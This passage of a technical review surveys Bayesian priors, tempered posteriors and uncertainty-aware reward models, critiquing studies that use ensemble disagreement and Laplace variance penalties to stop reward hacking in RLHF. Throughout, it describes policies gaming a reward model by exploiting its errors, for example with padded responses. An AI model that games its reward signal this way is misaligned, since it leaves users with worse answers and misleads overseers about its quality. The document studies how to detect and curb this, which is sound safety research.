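The simplest replacement, a Laplace prior with the same standard deviation as the tuned Gaussian, improved scores at $T=1$ without retuning. Since the Laplace prior puts more weights close to zero, some of the gain may come from stronger shrinkage, which a narrower Gaussian would also provide.

A learned prior did better still. Van der Vaart and colleagues fitted a flexible distribution with 11 parameters to the weights of each layer, using agents trained on other tasks and excluding the four test games. With this prior, the agent at $T=1$ nearly matched the one at $T=0$ in three of the games. The new priors made little difference at $T=0$, so the gain at $T=1$ probably came from a better spread of networks rather than better individual networks.

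Learned likelihoods performed badly. For each game, the researchers fitted a distribution to the errors of an agent that had already learned to play it, then used this distribution as the likelihood for a new agent. On Asterix the new agent learned nothing. On the other games the agent at $T=1$ scored higher than the one at $T=0$, so the cold posterior effect disappeared, but both scored far below agents that used only the learned prior. The fitted likelihood had a very sharp peak, which makes optimization difficult, and a beginner's errors are spread much more widely than an expert's, so a likelihood that accurately describes the final errors can still be a poor choice for training.

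These results support putting effort into a reward model's prior, but they are weak evidence about uncertainty penalties, because a wide posterior makes an explorer waste time on bad actions but makes a guard reject good answers. Van der Vaart and colleagues measured game scores but did not check whether the posterior variance was high where the Q-values were wrong.

### Priors over functions and over data

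Since weights are hard to have beliefs about, some researchers put the prior on the network's outputs. A Gaussian process, for example, is a distribution over functions defined by how strongly the outputs at any two inputs should be correlated. Suppose every score has prior mean 0 and variance $v$, and the correlation at distance $d$ is $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, where $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades. After one noise-free rating $y$, a response at distance $d$ from it has

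$$\mu=y\,e^{-d^2/2\ell^2},\qquad \sigma^2=v\big(1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}\big).$$

At a distance of $2\ell$, the mean has fallen to 14% of the rating and the variance has returned to 98% of its prior value. Both would help a guard, because an unfamiliar response gets a score near the default and a high variance.

Imposing such a prior on a neural network is difficult because the weights and architecture must produce outputs that follow the chosen distribution. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, do this by also training the activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers. They find that even a network with one wide hidden layer can then match complicated target priors. This makes it easier to choose a prior deliberately, but someone still has to choose how to measure the distance between answers. If a padded answer counts as close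 to a good one, it will also get a high score and low variance.

Distance from the training data may also be the wrong thing to measure. Slavutsky and Blei give an example with one input variable and two classes. A classifier trained only on data near the boundary between the classes can do well far from that data, because the answer there is obvious, but one trained only on data at the extremes may fail in the middle.

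*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) puts the prior on the distribution of the data rather than on the network's weights, for agents that explore as in deep Q-learning. Each draw from this distribution is a reweighted mixture of real and imagined examples. Training a network on each draw gives a set of networks whose disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. The paper argues that variational methods with priors on weights often underestimate uncertainty in gaps between clusters of data, and that its own method preserves uncertainty in regions without data. How well it does so depends on where the imagined examples lie. For a reward model, they would have to include padded or otherwise hacked responses with a wide range of possible ratings, so the designer would need some idea of what hacking looks like.

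### Priors from pretrained networks

A reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model, so a natural prior would be centred on that model's weights. This should help prediction, since those weights already encode a lot about text. Its effect on uncertainty estimates depends on how far the prior lets the weights move. Placing a posterior only on LoRA matrices is an extreme case, because the original weights stay fixed, which is equivalent to giving them zero prior variance.

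Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested a Gaussian prior built from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured how well two scores detected images from four other datasets. The first score was the entropy of the average prediction, which mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and the second was mutual information, the part of that entropy due to disagreement between weight settings. In a second experiment, they trained on 1,000 handwritten digits without pretraining, using a prior that mixes a narrow and a wide Gaussian. The table gives the probability, averaged over the four datasets, that an unfamiliar image scores higher than a familiar one, where guessing would give 50%.

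| Training data and prior | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pretrained Gaussian | 91.2% | 68.7% |
| Digits, mixture of two Gaussians | 91.8% | 90.4% |

With the pretrained prior, the network was less confident about unfamiliar images, but its posterior samples often gave similarly uncertain predictions instead of conflicting ones. On images of textures, mutual information scored 56.4%, not far above chance, while total entropy scored 96.9%. A guard that used only mutual information, the epistemic part of total entropy, would have missed most of this signal.

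Raina and Schmah blame the simple Gaussian prior and recommend more flexible ones. Their comparison can't establish this, because the two experiments also differ in dataset, network and pretraining. Both also use a mean-field approximation, which tends to hide disagreement. Still, the result is a warning for reward models, because a pretrained prior can produce accurate predictions and sensible overall confidence but an epistemic signal that is nearly useless on some inputs. A developer could check for this by computing both scores on responses from an optimization run.

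*σTransfer* (Bergna, Ruiz Mazo et al., 2026) shows that when networks are set up in the usual way, the same prior precision $\lambda$ can mean different amounts of uncertainty at different widths. With a posterior over only the last layer, the prior variance of a score is the sum of the squared features divided by $\lambda$. If the features stay similar in size, widening the layer from 128 to 4,096 units multiplies this variance by 32 and the standard deviation by 5.7. A penalty weight $k$ tuned on the small model would then penalize unfamiliar responses far too heavily in the large one.

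Their remedy combines a training setup designed to behave consistently across network widths with a prior whose precision in each layer depends on the width. A developer can then choose $\lambda$ on a small network and reuse it on a large one. When $\lambda$ was tuned on a public language model with 1 billion parameters and reused on one with 7 billion, the average negative log-likelihood across ten tasks was less than 0.0001 higher than when $\lambda$ was tuned on the larger model. But at any size, a value chosen for good predictions on validation data can work well for familiar responses and still give padded ones too little variance.

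## Experiments with uncertainty-aware reward models

The simplest test of a reward model's variance is to compare it with the model's errors on held-out preferences. A harder test is to optimize against the reward model and have a better judge score the results. Researchers have run both tests, but seldom on the same model.

### Variance and error on held-out preferences

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned ensembles of language models on 92,858 human comparisons of summaries. The main model had 417 million parameters. All members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained network, each with its own randomly initialized final layer. For each member, a coin flip gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0, so different members learned from different halves of the data.

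This reweighting is a form of the bootstrap. In a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, the spread it produces approximates the sandwich covariance, which has the right width even if the likelihood is wrong. But reweighting produces no spread in directions the data never cover, where only the random starting points can make the members disagree.

To measure errors, Gleave and Irving trained an oracle on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They trained ensembles on part of the data, using labels drawn from the oracle. For each comparison, they measured the ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's. The rank correlation between this error and the ensemble's variance was at most 0.36. The correlation rose modestly with more ensemble members and larger models, and the bootstrap made no significant difference.

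If error and variance were related like two Gaussian variables with this rank correlation, about a quarter of the comparisons in the top 10% by error would have below-median variance, and a guard would treat them as relatively safe.

A correlation of 0.36 does not by itself show that the variances were wrong, however. Even a perfect posterior has a correlation below 1, because a response with a wide distribution can still get an accurate score by luck. If errors were Gaussian and most standard deviations lay within a factor of 1.5 of the median, the rank correlation would be about 0.36 even with correct standard deviations. But such a posterior would be of little use as a guard, because it would penalize nearly all responses by similar amounts.

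Gleave and Irving also used the variance to decide which comparisons people should label. They picked the one on which the ensemble disagreed most out of every 16 random candidates, until they had 4,096 labels. The resulting models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, so a developer who checked only calibration would not have noticed that the epistemic part of the uncertainty estimate was weak. Gleave and Irving suspect that ensemble members fine-tuned from one pretrained model are too similar, and suggest pretraining several smaller models instead.

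### Four methods compared

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of attaching uncertainty to a reward model:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks that all read the same frozen language model's features
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters
- dropout, which switches off random units and measures how much the score changes over 20 tries
- a Bayesian linear head, which puts a Laplace posterior on the last layer only

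The starting models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Some were general language models from the Qwen 3 family, and others were versions already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The study trained them on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a public collection of comparisons with known answers.

Each method gives a response an interval, its score plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation. The model counts as confident about a comparison if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. Let $R$ and $W$ be the numbers of comparisons that the model gets right and wrong, and $R_c$ and $W_c$ the numbers of these on which it is confident. The study ranks models by

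$$\frac{R_c}{R+0.2\,W}-\frac{W_c}{W+0.2\,R}.$$

The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on one training set. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been tuned for preferences. Larger models brought diminishing returns. The study attributes this to overconfidence, because confident correct answers increased faster with size than confident errors decreased.

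This ranking is a poor guide to which model would make the best guard. A model that gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, and is confident about 400 of those and 50 of its errors, scores 0.34. It would score 0.40 if it were confident about everything, although its intervals would then flag none of its errors. The study partly prevents this by first discarding settings that are poorly calibrated on validation data.

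The overlap test also ignores correlation between the two scores. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.87, the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.51, but the test adds the two standard deviations and uses 2. Uncertainty about a shared offset therefore makes a model look unsure about comparisons that the offset doesn't affect. *RewardUQ* reduces this problem for the ensembles with a term from Eisenstein and colleagues that pulls the scores towards zero on average.

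#### The prior behind the Bayesian head

*RewardUQ* chose the prior precision $\lambda$ of the Bayesian head from 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, using validation data from the same source as the training data. The selected values included all three. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1 divides the standard deviation by ten in a direction that the comparisons don't constrain. The interval multiplier was 0.5 for the Bayesian head and 2 for dropout and the small-network ensemble, and the paper gives no reason for either value.

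The head also implicitly tempers the likelihood, with a temperature $T$ of at most 0.25. In a Bradley-Terry posterior, each comparison should add precision in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the preferred response. *RewardUQ* omits this factor to save computation, as earlier work on active learning did. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25, each comparison adds at least four times as much precision as it should, and about eleven times as much when $p=0.9$.

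As printed, the formulas also use two different priors. The fit minimizes the average loss plus $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2/2$, which for 62,000 comparisons corresponds to a prior precision of $62{,}000\,\lambda$. The variance formula adds only $\lambda$ to a sum over all comparisons. If the code follows the formulas, the prior variance used for the intervals is 62,000 times the one used for the scores. This could help guard against reward hacking, because it combines a cautious score with a wide interval for unfamiliar responses. But it means the selected $\lambda$ can't be read as an estimate of a good prior.

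The study left out policy optimization to examine the uncertainty estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning. Its results therefore apply to the kinds of response in RewardBench, and can't show whether the intervals widen on text that an optimizer has produced.

### Ensembles against a gold reward

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles under optimization pressure. Their gold reward, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They trained much smaller reward models on those labels, most with 44 million parameters. In half of the experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

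Each ensemble had five members, which were trained on the same data in different orders and started with different final layers. Coste and colleagues compared the average of the members' scores, the lowest score, and the average minus 0.5 times the variance.

The best-of-$n$ experiments used up to 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts. With clean labels, all three rules (the plain average, the lowest score, and the variance penalty) avoided over-optimization and improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a typical single model. Since averaging alone was enough, this result is not evidence that using the variance helped. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75%. The plain average over-optimized in this case but the other two rules did not, which is better evidence for using disagreement between the models.

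Over-optimization was harder to stop in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with $\beta=0.01$ stopped it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed $\beta=0.2$ for the same protection, which lowered the final gold score. Using disagreement between ensemble members therefore allowed a KL penalty one-twentieth as strong, but did not remove the need for one.

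A weight of 0.5 performed best on the gold reward, though many other values also worked. A developer with only human labels has no gold reward for tuning the weight. The worst-case derivation by Hahami and colleagues would give $k=1/(2\beta)=50$ at $\beta=0.01$, a hundred times the weight that Coste and colleagues used. Coste and colleagues still got good results, which suggests either that the derivation assumes too strong an adversary for this setting or that the KL penalty accounted for much of the result.

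#### Errors that every member makes

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained ensemble members separately to make them more varied. According to Yang and colleagues, Eisenstein's team found that this reduced reward hacking, but that optimization could still exploit all the members at once. The result is discouraging because Gleave and Irving had suggested separate pretraining as a remedy. It fits the theory of shared errors, because members with different starting points still learn from the same labels.

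Others have looked for ensembles that need less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three linear heads on one shared network. With a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the three heads reduced over-optimization in reinforcement learning compared with a single head. Yang and colleagues cite a comparison in best-of-$n$ sampling where ensembles that differed only in the last layer helped little, but ensembles of LoRA adapters did about as well as full ones. Heads on a shared network can differ only in how they use its features, so they share any error in those features.

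### A Laplace posterior on added weights

An ensemble changes both the reward score and its variance, so it is hard to tell which change helped. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a linearized Laplace posterior, whose mean is the score of the ordinary trained network. Any difference between their penalized and unpenalized results therefore comes from the variance.

They built the experiment in five steps:

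1. They fine-tuned a language model with 1.4 billion parameters to follow instructions. This was the policy that wrote the responses.
2. The policy wrote two responses to each training prompt, and the 7-billion-parameter gold model that Coste and colleagues had used chose the better one.
3. They trained a reward model with 70 million parameters on these preferences, adjusting only LoRA matrices of rank 8.
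4. They applied the linearized Laplace approximation to the trained LoRA weights, which gave each score a variance.
5. The policy wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. They selected the best response by the penalized or unpenalized score and checked it with the gold model.

With the ordinary score, the gold reward rose at first and then fell as $n$ grew. At large $n$, it declined less with the penalty, and the penalties were largest, as they should be if the selected responses were unfamiliar. Penalties based on the variance and on the standard deviation performed about equally well, though the variance was perhaps slightly better.

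This is the most direct evidence in favour of the guard, but it doesn't show why the variance helped. In uncovered directions the variance is just $\lVert g\rVert^2/\lambda$, so penalising it could work by disfavouring responses whose scores have large gradients $g$, regardless of the posterior's estimate of the reward. Yang and colleagues did not compare the variance penalty with simpler ones, such as a penalty on the size of the gradient or on how improbable the response is under the original language model.

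#### How they set the penalty and the prior

Yang and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 1 to 10, then larger ones up to 30, and plotted the gold reward for each. Large values reduced the gold reward more with the standard-deviation penalty than with the variance penalty. This may only be because most standard deviations were below 1, so the variance penalty subtracted less for the same $k$. Yang and colleagues do not report the prior precision or how they chose it.

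Varying $k$ from 1 to 30 in their sweep is equivalent to varying the temperature of the whole posterior by a factor of 30, because full cooling multiplies every Laplace variance by $T$. For example, a variance penalty with $k=10$ at $T=0.1$ equals one with $k=1$ at $T=1$.

The sweep also covers part of the question about the prior. Yang and colleagues trained the reward model without weight decay, so $\lambda$ affected only the variance. In directions that the comparisons don't cover, the variance penalty is $k\lVert g\rVert^2/\lambda$, so multiplying $k$ by ten has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by ten. In well-covered directions, $k$ still scales the penalty but $\lambda$ hardly affects it. The sweep can't show how the results depend on the ratio between the penalties for familiar and unfamiliar responses.

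#### Combining the posterior with an ensemble

They also fitted a Laplace posterior to each member of an ensemble and found a further improvement over the ensemble alone. Their formula treats the members' errors as independent, so the variance of the average score is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{ens}}=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of members. This leaves out the disagreement between members. Suppose that five members each report a variance of 1 and that their scores also have a variance of 1 around the average. The formula gives 0.2. If one treated the members as equally plausible alternatives instead, the variance would be the average within members plus the variance between them, which is 2. The smaller figure is correct only if the errors really are independent, and members trained on the same labels are unlikely to satisfy that condition.

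The paper's conclusion also mentions gains in reinforcement learning, but its results cover only best-of-$n$ sampling. At $n=12{,}500$ the KL divergence is at most 8.4, while some of Coste and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs passed 150, though the two figures are computed differently. Reinforcement learning can also find responses that the original policy would practically never write.

In all these gold-reward experiments, the gold model both labels the training data and scores the result, so if it prefers longer responses, that preference counts as part of the truth. Annotators' biases therefore cannot appear as errors. The experiments test whether variance catches errors from a small network, limited data or random label noise, which are the errors most likely to cause disagreement.

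### A prior that changes the scores

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, use Bayesian methods mainly to obtain better scores. Their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM) describes each response by 1,024 non-negative activations $a$, which measure how strongly the response shows each of 1,024 learned features. It multiplies these by non-negative weights $w$ that all responses share:

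$$r(x,y)=a(x,y)^\top w.$$

Both $a$ and $w$ have Gamma(1,1) priors, which allow only positive values. Their density is highest at zero, so they favour explanations that use few features. A language model predicts an approximate posterior for the activations of each response, with an independent Weibull distribution for each feature.

#### The temperature in the training objective

To train BNRM, Duan and colleagues maximize the expected log likelihood minus a weighted KL divergence from the prior. They call the weight $\eta$, but it behaves like a temperature and not like the learning rate $1/T$, so call it $c$ here. With $u$ for all the random quantities and $q$ for the approximate posterior, the objective is

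$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D\mid u)]-c\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Now define $p_c(u)=p(D\mid u)^{1/c}\,p(u)/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing out the logarithms gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D\mid u)]-c\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-c\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_c)+c\log Z.$$

The right-hand side is largest when $q=p_c$, the likelihood-tempered posterior with $T=c$. Duan and colleagues use $c=10^{-5}$, so by this formula every comparison counts 100,000 times.

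Their training algorithm averages the log likelihood over comparisons instead of adding it up, which changes the temperature of the shared weights. For $N$ comparisons, ordinary Bayes would then need $c=1/N$, and the actual temperature is $T=cN$. This is 0.4 for their dataset of 40,000 comparisons and 4 for the one of 400,000. The same setting therefore sharpens the posterior of the shared weights on the smaller dataset and flattens it on the larger one. The activations belong to individual responses, so their temperature doesn't grow with $N$ and stays very low. (The algorithm also prints the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The equivalence with tempering holds only for the direction in the main text.)

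Duan and colleagues measured accuracy at several values of the temperature $c$. Average accuracy over four test sets was highest at $c=10^{-5}$, the value they chose, and lowest at $10^{-6}$. On RewardBench, however, accuracy was 72.7% at $10^{-6}$ and 72.5% at $10^{-5}$, compared with 64.5% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Ranking accuracy was thus insensitive to a tenfold change in temperature. They did not measure how $c$ affects the variance or the result of optimization.

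#### Label noise and length

BNRM performed well with noisy labels. With 40,000 comparisons, a quarter of them reversed, it raised accuracy on held-out data from 66.0% to 71.8% and on RewardBench from 61.1% to 67.6%. Part of this gain reflects a weak baseline, since GRM, a reward model that also keeps training its language-modelling part, reached 71.1% and 65.0% under the same conditions.

The researchers also measured the correlation between score and length on a set of difficult comparisons in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation was 0.488 for the ordinary model and 0.123 for BNRM. BNRM thus greatly reduced one known bias without explicit information about length. Yet accuracy on these comparisons rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, so BNRM still scored the worse response higher in most of them.

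The quality-and-length example shows why a sparse prior need not pick the right feature. Suppose the weights on quality and length sum to 1 and both have Gamma(1,1) priors. The prior density depends only on their sum, so every split between them is equally likely. The padded response $(0,10)$ then has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.9, compared with 7.07 under the Gaussian prior with $\lambda=1$. Much of the spread disappears because the Gamma prior rules out negative weights. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves the padded response at 2.1, above the honest response's score of about 1. Rejecting the padded response would require subtracting about 1.4 standard deviations ($k \approx 1.4$). An approximation with independent weights, like the one in BNRM, would make the spread even smaller.

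#### What happened under optimization

In a best-of-$n$ test with up to 405 responses per prompt, an ordinary reward model showed signs of reward hacking, while the responses BNRM chose continued to score well under a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Duan and colleagues then used BNRM to train two language models by reinforcement learning. They describe no variance penalty in this training, so the policy was trained on the reward alone. These experiments test whether the prior improves the scores, but provide little evidence on whether posterior variance can identify bad scores.

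The reinforcement-learning results are also weaker than they appear from the paper's averages. The paper reports accuracy on eight benchmarks, but its printed averages for the untrained models do not match the individual results. Averaging the eight results gives the following.

| Language model | Before training, as printed | Before training, recomputed | After training with BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|
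| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.8% | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B | 55.7% | 62.1% | 62.3% |

For the first model, the improvement is 7.5 percentage points instead of 12.2. About 94% of it comes from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and RACE, a reading test. Accuracy on TriviaQA went from 33% to 72%. Training against a preference model is unlikely to teach that many facts, so the change may mostly be in how the model formats its answers. For the second model, the improvement nearly disappears. Four of the five competing reward models in the same table have higher recomputed averages, between 62.6% and 63.9%.

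Human judgments offer some independent support. Two experts compared 50 pairs of responses, and on average preferred the first model's responses after BNRM training in 51% of cases and its responses before that training in 31%. But to assess the effect on reward hacking, they would need to compare the BNRM-trained model with one trained for equally long against an ordinary reward model.

### Caution before optimization begins

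Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that starting from a cautious policy made later reward hacking worse. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. A coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the policy near its starting point. They then optimized each policy against the average score of three reward models and used accuracy on school mathematics problems as the true reward.

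| $\beta$ in the first stage | Cumulative hacking | Average ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Disagreement increased with $\beta$ even though the responses moved slightly closer to the reward models' training data. If this holds up, closeness to the training data is not a good substitute for posterior variance. But the experiment provides little support for either finding. It reports only one run for each of three values of $\beta$. Three runs would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the reported significance level below 0.05 can't be right. The penalty in the second stage also grew with $\beta$, so the runs differed in more than their starting points.

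The measure of hacking is also a problem. It divides the proxy reward and the true reward by their initial values, subtracts the true result from the proxy result, and adds up only the positive differences. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the difference fell to about −3 million. This would happen if measured accuracy started at zero and later rose to about 36%, because the formula would then divide by a tiny constant meant to prevent division by zero. Steps with negative differences add nothing to cumulative hacking, which could make this run look safer than the others.

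Sahoo and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a higher $\beta$ makes responses less varied, but their own proof implies the opposite, and the measured variety hardly differed between the three policies. The result is a reason to test cautious starting policies before relying on them, but it doesn't count against an uncertainty penalty, because the experiment never subtracted a penalty for disagreement.

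### Altered and invented comparisons

Changes to the training comparisons can also change the posterior variance, sometimes in the wrong direction. For example, a developer might add a mirrored copy of each comparison, with the two responses and the label swapped. The copy adds no information, because the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B is the same as the probability that B loses to A. But the likelihood now counts each comparison twice, which halves the variance in well-covered directions. *RewardUQ* mirrors only its test comparisons, to measure calibration, and this doesn't affect the posterior variance.

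Reversing labels at random can reduce the posterior standard deviation. If one response in a pair wins 95% of the time, its lead is about 2.9, and each comparison adds precision in proportion to $0.95\times0.05=0.048$. Reversing a quarter of the labels lowers the win rate to 72.5%, which reduces the fitted lead to about 1.0 and raises the factor to 0.199. The posterior standard deviation of the lead therefore falls by roughly half. The lead shrinks even more, so relative uncertainty rises, but a penalty weight tuned on clean labels will no longer balance reward and uncertainty in the same way. In directions the comparisons don't cover, the prior still sets the variance, so the penalty becomes larger relative to the leads.

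A developer can also invent comparisons for a direction that people's choices never covered. For example, the developer can express that length doesn't matter by pairing an answer with a padded version of itself and entering the pair twice, once with each response as the winner. The two labels together are most probable when the scores are equal. If the versions differ by one unit of length, the pair adds a precision of $2\times\tfrac14=\tfrac12$ to the weight on length, so five thousand such pairs add 2,500.

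In the quality-and-length example with $\lambda=1$, these pairs have almost the same effect as the altered copies. The padded response scores almost 0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Giving each invented pair a weight of 0.01 is a compromise. The pairs then add a precision of 25, and the padded response scores about 0.4, with a standard deviation of 1.9. It scores lower than the honest response even without a penalty, and the variance still shows that there is little evidence about length.

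The same approach works for other kinds of bad answer. People usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so their comparisons contain little information about answers that ignore the prompt. Pairing a good answer with one written for a different prompt, and labelling the first as better, supplies that information. The label is correct for most prompts, but it can be wrong for generic requests, where an answer to another prompt may be just as good. None of the experiments described here measured how invented comparisons affect posterior variance under optimization.

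### Varying the prior and the temperature

None of the studies described here reports a laboratory using reward uncertainty in production, and none varied the prior precision and the likelihood temperature separately while measuring gold reward. The design by Yang and colleagues would make that experiment possible with fairly little computation, because they compute the posterior after training and the candidate responses don't depend on it. If the gradients and gold scores of the 12.5 million responses were stored, each new combination of $\lambda$ and $T$ would require only recalculating the variances.

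The comparison would have to hold the average penalty on ordinary responses fixed, for instance by adjusting $k$ for each setting of the prior, because a larger penalty alone could improve the result. If the prior matters in the way the linear example suggests, different settings should select similar responses at small $n$ and increasingly different ones as $n$ grows, while accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changes.

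## Tempered posteriors: what changing the temperature repairs

Raising a likelihood to a power is equivalent to counting each observation more or fewer times. Tempering is therefore a sound repair when the likelihood gives the data too much or too little weight, which several papers argue happens in Bayesian neural networks. But a low temperature can also improve predictions for other reasons, and it may then remove variance from a reward model that is necessary to guard against reward hacking.

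### Augmented copies as correlated observations

Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, worked out how much evidence an augmented copy provides. In their simplest case, the task is to estimate a mean from numbers with noise variance $s^2$, and the developer makes $B$ copies of each number by adding fresh noise of variance $a^2$. The copies share the original's error, so their average has variance $s^2+a^2/B$. A likelihood that treats them as independent assumes $(s^2+a^2)/B$. The ratio of the two is the temperature at which the tempered posterior is exactly right:

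$$T^*=\frac{Bs^2+a^2}{s^2+a^2}.$$

For ten copies with $a^2=s^2$, this is 5.5. For ten exact copies it is 10, and tempering undoes the copying completely.

These temperatures are above 1, although augmentation is usually associated with cold posteriors, which have temperatures below 1. Bachmann and colleagues attribute the difference to how the copies are counted. Their formula counts all $B$ copies, while ordinary training code draws a new copy at each step but counts each original only once. The right temperature for that code is $T^*/B$, which is 0.55 in the example and always lies between $1/B$ and 1.

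The code needs a temperature below 1 only because its likelihood assumes observations with twice the noise. Augmentation has not added information here. Each original number supplies a precision of $1/s^2$, and its ten copies, analysed correctly, supply about 91% of that.

In regression, each copy also reuses the original's label. The copy's error is then the original error plus the change that the alteration makes to the true function, and the argument requires these changes to average zero. They don't in the quality-and-length example when people slightly dislike length, because every lengthened copy is worth 0.2 less than its label. Setting $T=2$ for the two versions of each response raises the standard deviation of the long response $(1.3,10)$ from 0.16 to 0.23, but the model's estimate is still more than seven standard deviations too high. Tempering can correct the amount of evidence,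 but it doesn't remove the effect of the wrong assumption about length on the mean.

To test the theory, Bachmann and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-20 with one designed to be largely insensitive to 90-degree rotations. If a network responds identically to all copies of an image, its errors on them are perfectly correlated, and ordinary code should not need a lower temperature because of the copies. Adding 90-degree rotations to the augmentation lowered the best temperature considerably for the ordinary network but barely changed it for the insensitive one.

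Tempering only the likelihood also gave the same best temperature as cooling the whole posterior. This is encouraging for a guard because it suggests a developer can get the predictive benefit of cooling without narrowing the prior.

### A likelihood that expects noisy labels

In *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) argue that the usual likelihood for classification overstates label noise. Suppose there are 100 classes and every set of class probabilities is equally plausible beforehand. One label then raises the expected probability of the observed class from 1% to only $2/101$, or about 2%. At $T=0.01$ the label counts as 100 labels, and the expected probability becomes $101/200$, or 50.5%. This higher confidence is more reasonable for a dataset such as CIFAR-10, where nearly all labels are correct. The calculation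 is only a guide, because a Gaussian prior over weights doesn't make every set of class probabilities equally plausible.

The argument is weaker for reward models. With two possible outcomes, the same calculation gives 67% after a single label, so there is less underconfidence to correct. Preference labels also reflect real disagreement, so if 60% of people prefer one response, a model that gives it a probability near 1 is overconfident.

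Kapoor and colleagues also show that random augmentation softens the likelihood further, because each of an image's $K$ possible versions counts as only $1/K$ of an observation. Cooling to $T=1/K$ would count every version in full, which they consider too much unless the network's predictions for the versions are independent. This agrees with the range Bachmann and colleagues derived.

That range doesn't reach the lowest temperatures that worked in practice. Wenzel and colleagues used flips and shifts of up to four pixels, which can produce at most $2\times9\times9=162$ versions of an image, so augmentation alone wouldn't justify a temperature below about 0.006. Their cold posteriors still predicted well at 0.0001. Either the low temperature was also correcting another fault, or test scores barely fall when the posterior is too narrow.

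Kapoor and colleagues use a noisy Dirichlet model as an alternative to tempering. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. The model keeps the usual likelihood and adds a prior that favours confident predictions on the training inputs, regardless of the predicted class. With $C$ classes and a noise parameter $\alpha$, the expected probability of an observed label is $(1+\alpha)/(1+C\alpha)$, which is again 50.5% for $C=100$ and $\alpha=0.01$. In their CIFAR-10 experiment with ResNet-18, the usual model was most accurate at $T=0.001$. The noisy Dirichlet model with $\alpha=10^{-6}$ had nearly its best accuracy at $T=1$, and its accuracy changed little with temperature.

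This alternative has an advantage for a guard because the extra prior applies only to training inputs, so it doesn't narrow the weights in directions the data never cover. For preference data, however, it would assume that nearly everyone agrees on each training pair, and a developer should use it only if that is true.

### Cold posteriors as a cure for underfitting

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting*, describe the effect without settling on one cause. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the log likelihood of the training data and $\eta=1/T$, so that the likelihood-tempered posterior is proportional to $p(\theta)e^{\eta\ell(\theta)}$. Differentiating the posterior average of any function $f(\theta)$ gives

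$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\mathbb{E}_\eta[f]=\mathrm{Cov}_\eta(f,\ell).$$

With $f=-\ell$, the average training loss changes at the rate $-\mathrm{Var}_\eta(\ell)$, which is never positive. Lowering the temperature therefore always improves the average fit to the training data. If it also improves test predictions, some other posterior beats the ordinary one on both, which Zhang and colleagues call underfitting. Their conclusion follows almost directly from that definition, but it is still useful because a wrong prior or likelihood can also cause overfitting, in which case a temperature above 1 predicts better. They demonstrate both cases in linear regression with an exact posterior, so the effect does not require approximation error.

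Suppose that a reward model's score for a response depends only on weights that don't affect the likelihood, and that the prior makes these weights independent of the others. The covariance in the same identity is then zero for both $f=r_\theta$ and $f=r_\theta^2$, so tempering the likelihood with any $\eta$ leaves the score's mean and variance unchanged. The prior doesn't have to be Gaussian.

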